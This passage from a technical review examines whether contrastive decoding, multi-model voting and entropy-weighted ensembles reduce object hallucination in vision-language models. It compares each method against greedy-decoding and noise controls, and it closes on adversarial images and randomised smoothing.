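Bendre and colleagues also tested the constraint on captions, because a shift towards "Yes" cannot explain gains there. The table shows CHAIRs, the percentage of captions with a hallucinated object, for 500 images.

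| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding has the lowest hallucination rate for every model. VCD uses the same constraint as the fourth row, so the contrast itself seems to add 4 to 5 points of hallucination. SID improves on the constraint alone only for LLaVA-1.5, and the 1.6-point gain is smaller than the standard error of each LLaVA-1.5 figure, which is about 2 points. The table does not show how many real objects the captions mention, so greedy decoding's lower rate could come partly from describing less.

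Yin and colleagues also found more hallucination with the contrast when all methods used greedy decoding. The CHAIRs score was 21.6 for plain decoding, 25.4 for VCD and 24.9 for SID. These scores are much lower than those in the table, so only comparisons within each study are meaningful.

As a further control, Bendre and colleagues kept the constraint but replaced the contrast on LLaVA-1.5 with random Gaussian noise of the same mean and spread. CHAIRs fell from 57.2 to 51.4 with the noise matched to VCD, and from 51.8 to 51.5 with the noise matched to SID. This shows that the captions did not need the information in the contrast, but not that noise reduces hallucination. The noise matched to VCD had a standard deviation of only 0.38 logits, too small to change most choices, so the result should be close to the 53.4 for the constraint alone.

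The researchers also counted how often the contrast raised the logits of object names. For VCD on LLaVA-1.5, it raised the logits of 66.5% of the hallucinated objects in the finished captions and 61.1% of the real ones. This count is biased because a token whose logit is raised is more likely to end up in the caption. A fairer comparison covers the ten most likely tokens at each step, whether or not the model used them. In that comparison, VCD's average effect on real and hallucinated objects differed by less than 0.1 logits for all three models. SID raised the logits of real objects by 0.3 to 0.7 more than those of hallucinated ones.

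That difference matters even where SID raised the logits of both groups. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *CONCOR* that softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so the contrast favours a real object whenever it raises that object's logit more than its hallucinated competitor's. SID therefore seems to provide some useful information about captions, though not enough to beat greedy decoding.

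### Do newer variants pass these tests?

Chen and colleagues built their benchmark to compare present and absent objects at the same point in an answer, before the constraint applies. They found that some contrastive methods consistently favour present objects, while others make strong corrections but also introduce more errors. Increasing α helps some methods and harms others, so VCD's failures do not necessarily apply to every variant.

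Their yes/no results single out AvisC, which uses attention to alter the image information in the second run.

| Method | "Yes" when the object is present | "Yes" when it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 74.4% | 8.1% |
| VCD | 76.6% | 10.4% |
| SID | 78.3% | 8.9% |
| AvisC | 76.0% | 7.0% |

A constant shift towards "Yes" can only raise both rates. AvisC raised the first and lowered the second, so such a shift alone can't explain its results. A reduction in randomness still could, because it also makes both kinds of answer more accurate. Yin and colleagues' greedy results for LLaVA-1.5 on MSCOCO imply rates of about 76% and 5%, at least as good as AvisC's, although the questions and models may differ.

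Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, compare the model's output for the original image with its output when all visual features are set to zero. On 50 images, this contrast predicted which words were hallucinated with an AUC of 0.588, which is weak but better than the model's confidence. Their decoding method, SAFE, scored 89.0% on POPE's random questions, compared with 86.7% for beam search, which compares several likely continuations without sampling. On adversarial questions, however, SAFE scored 82.6% and beam search 83.6%. SAFE correctly answered "Yes" for more of the objects that were present, but it also raised the rate of false "Yes" answers on the adversarial questions from about 9% to 17%, which again looks like a shift towards "Yes".

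The most favourable result against a greedy baseline comes from audio. *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that contrastive decoding with altered audio raised Qwen2.5-Omni's score on the SAKURA benchmark from 69.6% to 82.7%, far outside the confidence intervals. The same method raised DeSTA2.5-Audio's score by only 1.1 points, and on another benchmark it lowered Audio Flamingo 3's score by 1.1 points. Subtraction can sometimes beat greedy decoding, perhaps when a model uses its input poorly, but the gain may not carry over to other models.

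### Decoding by Perturbation

*Decoding by Perturbation* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the image intact and varies the question. At each step, the method replaces words to make three altered prompts, with stronger changes when the model is less certain of the next token.

One part of the method treats image regions that the model attends to consistently across all the prompts as evidence, and regions that get weak, unstable attention as suspicious. It blurs each kind in turn to measure how the model's internal state changes, then strengthens the influence of the evidence and weakens that of the suspicious regions.

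The other part works on the logits. It subtracts twice the difference between the average altered logits and the original ones. Without the attention step, the final score would be

3 · original − 2 · average of the three altered prompts

This is VCD's formula with α = 2, except that it first averages several distorted inputs, which should reduce the random error that subtraction adds.

With greedy decoding, LLaVA-1.5's POPE accuracy rose from 84.1% to 87.2% on random questions and from 71.7% to 77.4% on adversarial ones. On random and popular questions, the model confirmed more present objects and rejected more absent ones, so a constant shift toward "yes" or "no" cannot explain those gains. When the same researchers ran VCD, it lowered accuracy on both random and adversarial questions.

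There are still reasons for caution. *Revisit What You See* (2025) reports greedy scores for LLaVA-1.5 that average 87.1% on random questions across the same three image collections, as high as Decoding by Perturbation's result, and 71.9% on adversarial ones, so the adversarial gain looks more convincing. But POPE asks about the same present objects in all three settings, so the method's recall should be similar in each. It was 90.1% in one and about 92% in the other two, while the plain model's recall hardly varied. The random choice of replacement words might explain some of the difference, but probably not two points over thousands of questions.

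The method also uses a separate object detector to make sure that the replacement words do not name anything in the picture. Part of the gain could come from this detector, and a test without it would show how much. Jia and colleagues do not compare the method with random noise in their main experiments.

On MMHal-Bench, where GPT-4 judges free-form answers to 96 questions, the hallucination rate fell from 59.4% to 49.0%, a difference of ten answers. The paper acknowledges that the method is less suited to general requests such as "Describe the image in detail", because they contain few words that can be meaningfully altered. CHAIR measures hallucination on requests of this kind.

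### Does subtraction make answers steadier?

A method that does not reduce hallucination might still reduce answer flips. Jung and colleagues tested VCD on VisFlip, which compares each answer with the model's original one. On physics questions whose images had altered exposure, VCD restored the original answer in 60.7% of the cases where Qwen3-VL-8B had flipped. But it kept only 84.6% of the answers that had not flipped and 81.6% of the answers to unaltered images. With Gemma-3-12B, it restored 42.4% of the flipped answers and kept about 66% in each of the other two groups.

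VCD is a net benefit only if altering the image flips the answer often enough. If a share f of altered images flips the answer, VCD on Qwen3-VL-8B restores the original answer for 0.607f of the images and loses it for 0.154(1 − f). The two are equal when f is about 20%, and below that VCD loses more answers than it restores. Rosenfeld and colleagues measured flip rates of only 4% to 9% per copy in other models, though exposure changes in physics questions may cause more flips.

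These figures do not measure accuracy, and VisFlip does not show whether VCD's answers stay the same across copies. Still, VCD changes 18% of the answers about untouched images, which is a lot for a method meant to steady them, and it roughly doubles the computation.

Part of the recovery may not come from the contrast. Most copies of a typical unstable image lead to the original answer, so another small, random change to a flipped copy might also restore it. FlipDir, which Jung and colleagues propose, weakens the activation patterns associated with flips, but only when the next token is uncertain. It recovered slightly more on the same questions (64.5%) and kept 87.4% of the answers to unaltered images, but it needs the model's weights and separate calibration for each kind of visual change.

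### Controls for any decoding method

When a new method is compared with the plain model, both should decode greedily, even if the method normally samples. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) found that greedy decoding beat a common form of sampling on POPE for all four models tested, so a sampled baseline makes almost any method that reduces randomness look good. *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026) includes the greedy comparison and reports that its decoding method still had the lowest CHAIR scores.

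For yes/no questions, researchers should compare the method with a constant shift, which adds the same number to every margin. They should choose that number on separate questions. Reporting the "Yes" rates separately for present and absent objects gives a quick first check. Captions have no direct equivalent of this shift, so researchers should compare the method with the constraint alone and report caption length and the share of real objects mentioned.

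A comparison with unstructured noise should replace the method's correction with random changes of the same size, drawn separately for each token's logit, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For tests of stability, the equivalent is another random but benign change to the image. Several runs with different draws are necessary, since a single draw could beat the method or lose to it by chance.

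## How are several models combined, and how independent are they?

Combining several models can correct errors that one model makes on every copy of an input. How much it helps depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

### Equal votes and weighted votes

Equal votes make sense if the models are about equally accurate. If they are not, the operator can measure each model's accuracy p on questions with known answers and use the log-odds weights mentioned earlier:

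ln(p / (1 − p))

The weight is zero for a model that is right 50% of the time and negative below that.

Suppose three models count the dogs in a photograph. Their answers are invented, but their accuracies are those Bugaud measured on VQAv2, a benchmark of general questions about photographs.

| Model | Accuracy | Weight | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-8B | 86.3% | 1.84 | three |
| InternVL3-8B | 60.6% | 0.43 | four |
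| Phi-4-multimodal | 60.4% | 0.42 | four |

With equal votes, "four" wins by two to one. With weighted votes, "three" wins by 1.84 to 0.85.

The weights follow from Bayes' rule, assuming that the models err independently and that "three" and "four" are the only possible answers and equally likely beforehand. Molmo2's answer favours "three" by 6.30 to 1, and the other two models' answers together favour "four" by 1.54 × 1.53 = 2.36 to 1, so "three" is about 2.7 times as likely as "four". Each model's weight is the logarithm of its odds, so adding the weights is equivalent to multiplying the odds.

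Among models of similar accuracy, the weights rarely change the result. Two models that are each right 82% of the time have a combined weight of 3.03, so they still outvote Molmo2. The weights also ignore correlation, so a model that always makes the same mistakes as another still gets full weight, even though it adds no information.

### Seventeen models, about three voters

Bugaud tested voting on 17 models from eight families, where a family is a line of related models such as Qwen2.5-VL. Five of the models are from Qwen2.5-VL, five other families have two models each, and the remaining two have one each. The table shows accuracy in per cent on three benchmarks and the average correlation between two models' scores across questions.

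| | VQAv2 | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 86.29 | 82.88 | 64.25 |
| Equal votes | 86.25 | 85.67 | 63.72 |
| Weighted votes | 86.70 | 85.87 | 64.02 |
| Correlation within families | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Correlation across families | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Effective voters | 2.86 | 3.59 | 2.49 |

Weighted voting added 3.0 points on TextVQA and 0.4 on VQAv2, but on GQA it scored slightly below the best model. The gain was largest where the correlations were lowest, as theory predicts. However, three benchmarks are too few to establish a pattern, and the GQA result may instead be due to the accuracy gap between models. LLaVA-NeXT was 3 points more accurate on GQA than any other model, and the vote mixed its answers with those of 16 weaker models.

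Models from the same family clearly share more errors, but errors are also highly correlated across families. Choosing models from different families therefore removes only a small part of the dependence.

The number of effective voters in the table is not the one from the earlier formula for the variance of an average. Bugaud splits the variation in the models' errors into uncorrelated components and computes

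1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s₁₇²)

where each s is one component's share of the total. Seventeen equal components would give 17. On VQAv2, a single component accounts for 58% of the variation, and the result is 2.86. The formula for averages gives an even lower number. Only 15 of the 136 pairs of models belong to the same family, so the average correlation is about 0.55, which corresponds to 1.75 effective voters.

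Bugaud sorted the VQAv2 questions by which models answered them correctly, to see where voting helps or hurts. Correct answers can score below 100% because the benchmark gives partial credit when human annotators disagree.

| Who is right | Share of questions | Best model's score | Weighted vote's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 41.6% | 97.8 | 97.9 |
| Best model and vote | 47.7% | 91.5 | 91.7 |
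| Best model but not the vote | 2.5% | 78.9 | 0.0 |
| Some models but not the best | 7.1% | 0.0 | 30.6 |
| No model | 1.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The vote corrects some of the best model's wrong answers, which raises overall accuracy by about 2.2 points. It also overrules the best model's correct answer on 2.5% of the questions, which lowers it by about 2.0 points, so the net gain over the best model is only about 0.2 points.

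All these results concern the accuracy of short answers. The study does not measure hallucination, and accuracy falls when a model miscounts dogs or misreads a sign, just as it does when the model invents an object.

### Voting within families first

If every model has an equal vote, the five Qwen2.5-VL models get five votes even when they all make the same mistake. To address this, Bugaud uses a two-stage vote. First, the members of each family choose one answer by weighted vote. The families then vote, with each family's vote weighted by the accuracy of its joint answer.

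Suppose the five Qwen2.5-VL models, both InternVL models and both Idefics models answer "four", while the other eight models answer "three". "Four" wins by nine to eight if each model gets one vote, but "three" wins by five to three if each family gets one vote.

| Rule | VQAv2 | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted votes of all 17 models | 86.70 | 85.87 | 64.02 |
| Families first | 86.57 | 85.27 | 64.18 |
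| Best model of each family only | 86.63 | 85.13 | 64.02 |
| Lower weights for large families | 86.87 | 86.07 | 64.33 |
| Trained classifier | 87.38 | 86.48 | 66.47 |

Voting by family lowered accuracy on two of the three benchmarks. Across all VQAv2 questions, it corrected 375 wrong answers and spoiled 404 correct ones. The paper emphasises that voting by family scored 26% on the VQAv2 questions where the best model was right and the ordinary vote was wrong. The ordinary vote scores zero on those questions by definition, so no other rule could do worse there.

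Bugaud attributes the loss on TextVQA to weak families gaining too much influence, and names InternVL3 and Phi-4, which were right less than half the time. The formula makes this doubtful. When a family has two members and their answers differ, it always uses the answer from the member with the larger weight, so InternVL3's answer can never replace that of the more accurate InternVL2. Phi-4, alone in its family, would have a weight close to zero.

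A more likely cause is the loss of useful votes. The five most accurate models on TextVQA all come from the two Qwen families, which have seven of the 17 votes when each model gets one, but only two of eight when each family gets one. The second member of every two-model family also has no effect on the vote, which explains why the results are so close to those for one model per family.

A milder correction worked better. It divides each model's weight by the size of its family raised to the power 0.4 and multiplies the result by the accuracy of the family's best member. The division makes the five Qwen2.5-VL models count as about 2.6 models instead of five or one. The correction beat ordinary weighted voting on all three benchmarks, though by no more than about 0.3 points.

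The largest gains came from a classifier trained on labelled questions to choose among the candidate answers, using information such as how many models and model families support each one. Training it takes far more labelled data than fitting a set of weights. On GQA it reached 66.5%, although at least one model was right on 83.4% of the questions.

Four models from four families scored 87.19% on VQAv2 with weighted voting, half a point more than all 17 models. This may be the more useful result for an operator who pays for every model. A lucky choice of four could explain part of the lead, but the other 13 models clearly added little accuracy.

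### Do different developers' models make different mistakes?

Most direct evidence on this question comes from text-only models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. The average was 42% in one large collection of benchmark results and 60% in another, roughly double the baseline or more. Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about 7 percentage points in the first collection and 2 in the second. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, which reduces the benefit of combining the best models.

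In the same study, a Llama 3.2 model that accepts images gave the same wrong answer as a text-only Llama 3.1 model in 97% of the cases where both were wrong. The multimodal model builds on the related text model, so adding an image encoder does not necessarily lead to different errors. Two multimodal models with different names may also share a language model.

Other studies find even less difference between families. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked models for rough estimates of quantities and found that their errors were not distinguishably more correlated within a family than across families. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 answers from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o,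 Claude and Gemini, which come from three companies. Some correlation is expected because unpredictable events push every forecaster's error in the same direction, but the paper cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

Whether voting is worthwhile depends on more than how correlated the models are. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 text-only multiple-choice questions. A majority vote scored 0.843, below the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.905, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The models' answers clustered more by ability than by developer. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

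Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help because the models tend to make the same mistakes. On questions that some models got wrong, those models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. That figure may overstate the agreement, because when only one model gets a question wrong, it necessarily agrees with itself.

The study's results also support a more favourable view of voting. The vote scored almost 10 points higher than the average model, which scored 0.746, and was more accurate than 11 of the 15 models. It lost to the best model partly because every model had an equal vote, including two that scored below 0.6. The study does not test weighted votes, so its claim that no unsupervised rule could recover the lost answers goes further than the evidence.

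Voting gains little even when the members are chosen with hindsight. *BioEVAL* (2026) searched for the best five-model vote on 359 bioengineering questions and found one that scored 0.925, compared with 0.900 for the best single model, a difference of about nine questions. The researchers describe this gain as an upper bound because they chose the five models on the same questions. The winning group included a Qwen model with only 0.8 billion parameters, which suggests either that a weak model can contribute if its errors are unusual or that an exhaustive search will find some lucky combination.

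*SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges of whether answers were correct. The best of ten three-model juries scored 89.61% and the best single judge scored 89.55%, but the jury needed three times as many model runs.

### Adaptive Token Ensemble Decoding

Adaptive Token Ensemble Decoding, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2025, combines several multimodal models at every token, so it also works for captions. It gives more weight to models that are more certain about the next token, as measured by low entropy, so it needs no labelled questions to set the weights.

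At each step, the method works as follows:

1. Every model runs on the original image and on a noisy copy. Visual contrastive decoding then subtracts the noisy scores, which gives one distribution over the next token per model.
2. The system computes the entropy of each distribution and sorts the models from most to least certain. The most certain model starts with a weight of 1 and the others with 0.
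3. The system mixes in the next model, trying weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and keeps the mixture with the lowest entropy. It repeats this for each remaining model.
4. If the lowest entropy comes from leaving a model out, the system skips that model. If the entropy falls below a set threshold, the search stops early.
5. The system chooses a token from the final mixture and adds it to every model's partial answer.

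On a yes/no question, this search should never mix models. Suppose three models give "Yes" probabilities of 95%, 20% and 20% for the bench question. Their entropies are 0.20, 0.50 and 0.50. Mixing the first model with either of the others would move the probability closer to 50% and raise the entropy, so the search keeps the first model at full weight and answers "Yes". A majority vote would answer "No", and so would a plain average, which gives "Yes" a probability of 45%.

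This holds for any two-option question, whether the system mixes probabilities or logits, because a mixture of two margins cannot be further from zero than the larger of the two. The method in effect follows the most confident model.

Captions leave more room for genuine combination, provided the system mixes logits. If one model splits its probability between "phone" and "camera" and another between "phone" and "book", adding their logits favours "phone" and lowers the entropy. Averaging their probabilities would never bring the entropy below that of the more certain model. The paper's formulas and text do not make clear whether the system mixes logits or probabilities.

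### What the POPE results compare

Li and colleagues combined LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-NeXT, three open models from 2023 and early 2024. Each contains a language model with 7 billion parameters. The table shows their accuracy on POPE.

| System | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, sampling | 83.9% | 80.8% | 76.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5, OPERA | 88.9% | 82.8% | 79.2% |
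| LLaVA-1.5, self-introspective decoding | 89.5% | 85.1% | 83.2% |
| Three models, no contrast | 88.7% | 83.6% | 78.9% |
| Three models, with contrast | 89.8% | 86.7% | 83.0% |

The full method scores about 6 points higher on average than LLaVA-1.5 with sampling. But sampling is a weak baseline, and preferring the most certain prediction makes the output less random, much as lowering the temperature does. The comparison does not include plain greedy decoding. *Revisit What You See* reported a greedy average of 87.1% for LLaVA-1.5 on the random questions, so greedy decoding alone would account for most of the ensemble's gain there.

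OPERA is a better reference point. It uses beam search, without random sampling, and penalizes certain attention patterns. With one model, it averages 83.6% over the three columns, almost the same as the 83.7% for three models without contrast. Self-introspective decoding on LLaVA-1.5 alone averages 85.9%, slightly below the full ensemble's 86.5%. These results give little evidence that the extra models themselves improved accuracy.

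The contrast adds 2.8 points to the three-model ensemble in this table and 1.3 points in a separate test on MSCOCO images. Given the critiques of contrastive decoding, some of that gain may come from answering "Yes" more often. The amount of noise also needs tuning, because the strongest setting gave the best POPE accuracy but lowered the total on the four hallucination subtasks of MME from 617 without noise to 577.

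The entropy weights, which favor the more certain model, do help when one model is much weaker. Over all 14 MME subtasks, LLaVA-1.5 scored 1,715 and InstructBLIP 1,386. Averaging the two with equal weights gave 1,438, far below LLaVA-1.5 alone, while the entropy weights gave 1,718, only 3 points above it.

On POPE, equal weights averaged 84.2%, simple weights based on each model's entropy averaged 87.2%, and the full greedy search averaged 87.3%. Searching for the best mixture therefore added only 0.1 points, and nearly all of the gain over equal weights came from giving certain models more weight.

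### Fewer affected captions, as many invented objects

The caption results look better at first. The table shows both CHAIR scores, as percentages, for 500 images and two limits on caption length. The single models generated their captions by sampling.

| System | CHAIRs, 64 tokens | CHAIRi, 64 tokens | CHAIRs, 512 tokens | CHAIRi, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 24.8 | 8.9 | 51.3 | 16.8 |
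| InstructBLIP | 30.3 | 13.9 | 55.6 | 24.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 24.3 | 8.5 | 42.6 | 14.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP | 15.3 | 10.9 | not reported | not reported |
| All three | 11.4 | 8.1 | 34.0 | 17.1 |

With the short limit, the three-model ensemble halved the share of captions that contain an invented object. The share of mentioned objects that are invented was 8.1%, barely below LLaVA-NeXT's 8.5%. With the long limit, the ensemble's share of invented objects rose to 17.1%, higher than for either LLaVA model alone.

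The ensemble could produce this pattern by mentioning fewer objects overall, so that fewer captions contain an error even though each object is as likely to be wrong as before. Or its errors may be concentrated in fewer captions. If every system mentioned the same number of objects in its long captions, the ensemble's captions that contain invented objects would have about one and a half times as many of them as LLaVA-1.5's.

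The ensemble's long captions averaged 107 tokens, compared with 101 for LLaVA-1.5. But a longer caption does not necessarily name more objects, and the tables do not include the share of real objects mentioned. Without that figure, the fall in CHAIRs is weak evidence that the ensemble perceives images more accurately.

Greedy decoding may again explain part of the gain. When Fang and colleagues tested Dropout Decoding, greedy captions from InstructBLIP and LLaVA-NeXT scored 27.9 and 28.8 on CHAIRs. Both scores are below the ensemble's 34.0, although the images and perhaps the caption lengths differed.

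The method also needs a lot of computation. Three models that each read an original and a noisy image need six runs per token, and all three must fit in memory. The weight search added much more time. Widening its steps from 0.05 to 0.5 cut the total time by 93% and made the method about 10% faster than Ensemble Decoding, the sub-image method. With the finer steps used in the main experiments, the method was therefore about 13 times slower than Ensemble Decoding. The search only reweights scores that the models have already produced, so better software could probably speed it up.

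The most questionable assumption is that certainty indicates reliability. Some models are more certain than others, and one that is routinely overconfident would dominate the ensemble even when it was wrong. Newer models also make confident mistakes. *SpecLook* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) accepted answers from Qwen3-VL-2B whenever its confidence score reached 98%. Across 10,791 questions, 700 of the accepted answers were wrong.

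### Joining models that use different tokens

Token-level averaging requires the models to share a vocabulary. Li and colleagues' older models did, but many other combinations do not. For example, one model might represent "cellphone" as a single token while another splits it into "cell" and "phone".

*Dynamic Collaboration of Multi-Language Models based on Minimal Complete Semantic Units* (2025) summarises several ways to combine text-only models with different vocabularies. Some use the tokens that two vocabularies share as anchors. They either use these anchors to learn a matrix that converts one model's probabilities into the other's vocabulary, or describe every token by its relation to the anchors. UNITE considers only the union of each model's most likely tokens, so it does not need to align the full vocabularies. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models*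 (2025) instead proposes shrinking the vocabulary itself.

These methods address the mismatch between models' tokens, which is the same whether or not the models also read images. They need next-token probabilities from every model, so they do not help with services that return only text. They also do not make the models' errors less correlated.

Models with different vocabularies are simpler to combine when a question has a fixed set of answers, because the candidate answers are the same for every model. Ding and Zhang read each model's probability for every candidate, such as A, B, C and D, rescale each model's probabilities to add up to 1, and multiply them across models. For a yes/no question, if one model gives "No" 70% and another gives it 40%, the products are 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 for "No" and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for "Yes". Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives "No" a combined probability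 of 61%.

One system pairs the small Qwen3-VL-2B with a larger model, such as DeepEyes-7B. The small model answers and marks a region that seems relevant, then answers again after seeing an enlarged crop of that region. If its answer stays the same and it is confident, the system stops there. Otherwise, the larger model answers from the whole image, and the system combines its answer with the small model's.

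On POPE, the two models alone averaged 89.6% and 88.4% with greedy decoding, and the faster version of the combined system reached 90.7%, a gain of about one point over a sound baseline. Part of the gain comes from the crop, but the combination also beat each model reading its own crop. For these yes/no questions, the system takes the small model's strongest "Yes" from several views and adds the larger model's score, rather than simply multiplying probabilities. This could raise false "Yes" answers as well as true ones, and overall accuracy does not show how much each changed.

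Ding and Zhang also state how correlation limits any rule that picks one of two models' answers. If the error rates are e₁ and e₂ and the errors have correlation ρ, such a rule can be right at most

1 − e₁e₂ − ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

of the time, because it must fail when both models are wrong. For two models that are each wrong on 20% of questions, the limit is 96% if their errors are independent. At a correlation of 0.53, the average that Bugaud found across families on VQAv2, it falls to 87.5%.

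The operator can influence this correlation by giving the models different views. When Ding and Zhang showed the crop to DeepEyes-7B as well, it became more accurate on its own, but its errors overlapped more with the small model's. Combined accuracy fell from 78.5% to 76.9% on HR-Bench, a set of questions about small details in large images, and from 90.7% to 90.3% on POPE. It rose slightly on a third benchmark, and results with another large model were mixed. Separate views are therefore worth testing, but they don't always improve accuracy.

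### Combining frontier multimodal models

Few studies have combined the strongest recent multimodal models. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (Saluru, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on multiple-choice questions about short videos. Gemini received the full video and Claude 24 still frames.

Three Gemini runs on the same 172 test questions scored 76.1%, 78.5% and 80.2%, although the temperature was zero. A vote among them scored 77.4%. Saluru compares this with the best run and concludes that voting hurts. The average run, 78.3%, is a fairer comparison because nobody knows in advance which run will be best. The vote was less than two questions below that average, so it made no clear difference.

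A six-way vote with five Gemini runs and one Claude run scored 80.3%. Because one model family held five of the six votes, Claude could change the result only when the Gemini runs were split. Accepting Gemini's answer when its three main runs agreed, and Claude's answer otherwise, worked better. This method scored 82.0% on the test set, with three more questions correct than the best Gemini run.

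On the larger validation set of 1,001 questions, which gives firmer evidence, the method scored 68.4%, compared with 67.0% for the best Gemini run. This is a gain of about 14 questions among the 207 that went to Claude. The extra calls cost about $50. The reported comparisons do not include Claude answering every question alone, so it is unclear whether the gain comes from combining the models or from Claude being better at this kind of question.

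Frontier models can also differ too much in accuracy for a simple vote to work well. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested whether four commercial models could tell which way the symbols on eye-test charts pointed. In their fast modes, the GPT model was right 97.0% of the time, Grok 64.1% and Gemini 43.0%. At least three of the four agreed on only 68.9% of the symbols. A rule that requires three matching answers could therefore be right on at most 68.9% of the symbols, far below the GPT model's 97.0% alone.

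The models in this test also shared a tendency to answer "right". If every symbol on a chart pointed right, they would agree and score highly even if they could not read the symbols. Before building an ensemble, an operator would benefit from testing each candidate on a few hundred labelled questions of the intended kind, with the correct answers evenly balanced. The operator could use the results to set the voting weights and identify models that fail on the same questions. The results might also show that one model works better alone.

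## Can ensembling protect against images made to mislead?

A crafted perturbation is a change to an input that someone has chosen because it makes a model fail, and papers call the changed input an adversarial example. The change can be too small for a person to notice. The pixel shifts and rewordings discussed so far, by contrast, were not aimed at any particular model.

A low average flip rate is weak evidence of safety against images made to mislead. If one in a million of the permitted changes to the bench photograph changed the answer from "No" to "Yes", a test with 27 random copies would almost certainly find no flips, even though an attacker needs only one.

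Coordinated changes to an image also have a much larger combined effect than random ones. An image of 336 by 336 pixels has three colour values per pixel, or 338,688 in total. If every value had the same small influence on the margin, random changes would mostly cancel, and their typical combined effect would grow only with the square root of the number of values. Changes that all pushed the margin the same way would have an effect that grew with the number itself, making it about 582 times as large for this image.

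Real models are more complicated, but crafted changes still harm them far more than random noise does. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested LLaVA-1.5 with its usual image encoder, CLIP. When crafted changes moved each colour value by at most 8 of its 255 steps, average accuracy on four question-answering benchmarks fell from 54.6% to 12.5%. A stronger attack reduced it to zero. Adding random noise to ordinary images hardly affected the same model's accuracy.

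Images crafted to mislead a model can also make it hallucinate. *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Robust Local Perception Search* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model could not correctly list the objects in a distorted picture of a dog, but recognised the dog when asked only about the object on the left. This gives some reason to hope that combining the answers to several queries would help, but an attacker who knows about the ensemble may look for an image that makes the combined answer wrong too.

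### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is an input ensemble with a mathematical guarantee against every change up to a certain size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed its standard form for image classifiers in 2019. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, describe the procedure:

1. Make many copies of the image and add independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value.
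2. Classify each copy and take the most common class.
3. Use the vote count to compute p, a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy falls into that class. The bound holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%.
4. If p is above 50%, return the class and a radius. Otherwise, abstain.

For two classes, the radius is

σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.32. This is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of all squared changes, with colour values running from 0 to 1.

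To see where the formula comes from, imagine the noisy copies as a cloud around the image. An attacker who moves the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud by r. If r is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote shares cannot change much. In the worst case, all the wrong answers lie on the side towards which the cloud moves. Even then, the winning class keeps a probability of at least

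Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

In the example, this is 81% at a distance of 0.1 and 68% at 0.2, and it reaches 50% at 0.32.

The argument doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so black-box access is enough. But the guarantee applies to the vote over noisy copies, not to the model's answer on the original image, so an operator who wants the protection has to run the vote every time.

### Stable answers can still be false

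If a model reports the non-existent bench on at least 90% of noisy copies, the vote is guaranteed to return the hallucinated "Yes" for every image within 0.32 of the photograph. A model that ignored the image would get the largest possible radius, because noise would never change its answer.

This is a practical concern because smoothing needs strong noise, which hides visual evidence. Yin and colleagues found with LLaVA-1.5 that such noise can also push a model towards answering "No".

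The radius is also small for an image of ordinary size. A distance of 0.32, spread evenly over 338,688 colour values, changes each one by about a seventh of a brightness step. The 8-step changes that Malik and colleagues allowed can reach a distance of 18. Most benign perturbations are larger still. If shifting a photograph by four pixels typically changed each colour value by a tenth of its range, the distance would be about 58, so the guarantee would not cover it.

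When an image's width and height double, the same change to each pixel adds up to twice the distance, so a fixed radius offers less protection. Neighbouring pixels in larger images repeat much of the same information, so these images may tolerate more noise, which could offset part of the loss.

The number of model calls limits the radius too. If all n copies agree, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n).

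| Copies, all in agreement | Lower bound p | Radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.1% | almost 0 |
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 1.60 |

Even 10,000 unanimous answers would not cover a change of one brightness step in every colour value, which has a distance of 2.3.

### Smoothing for multimodal models

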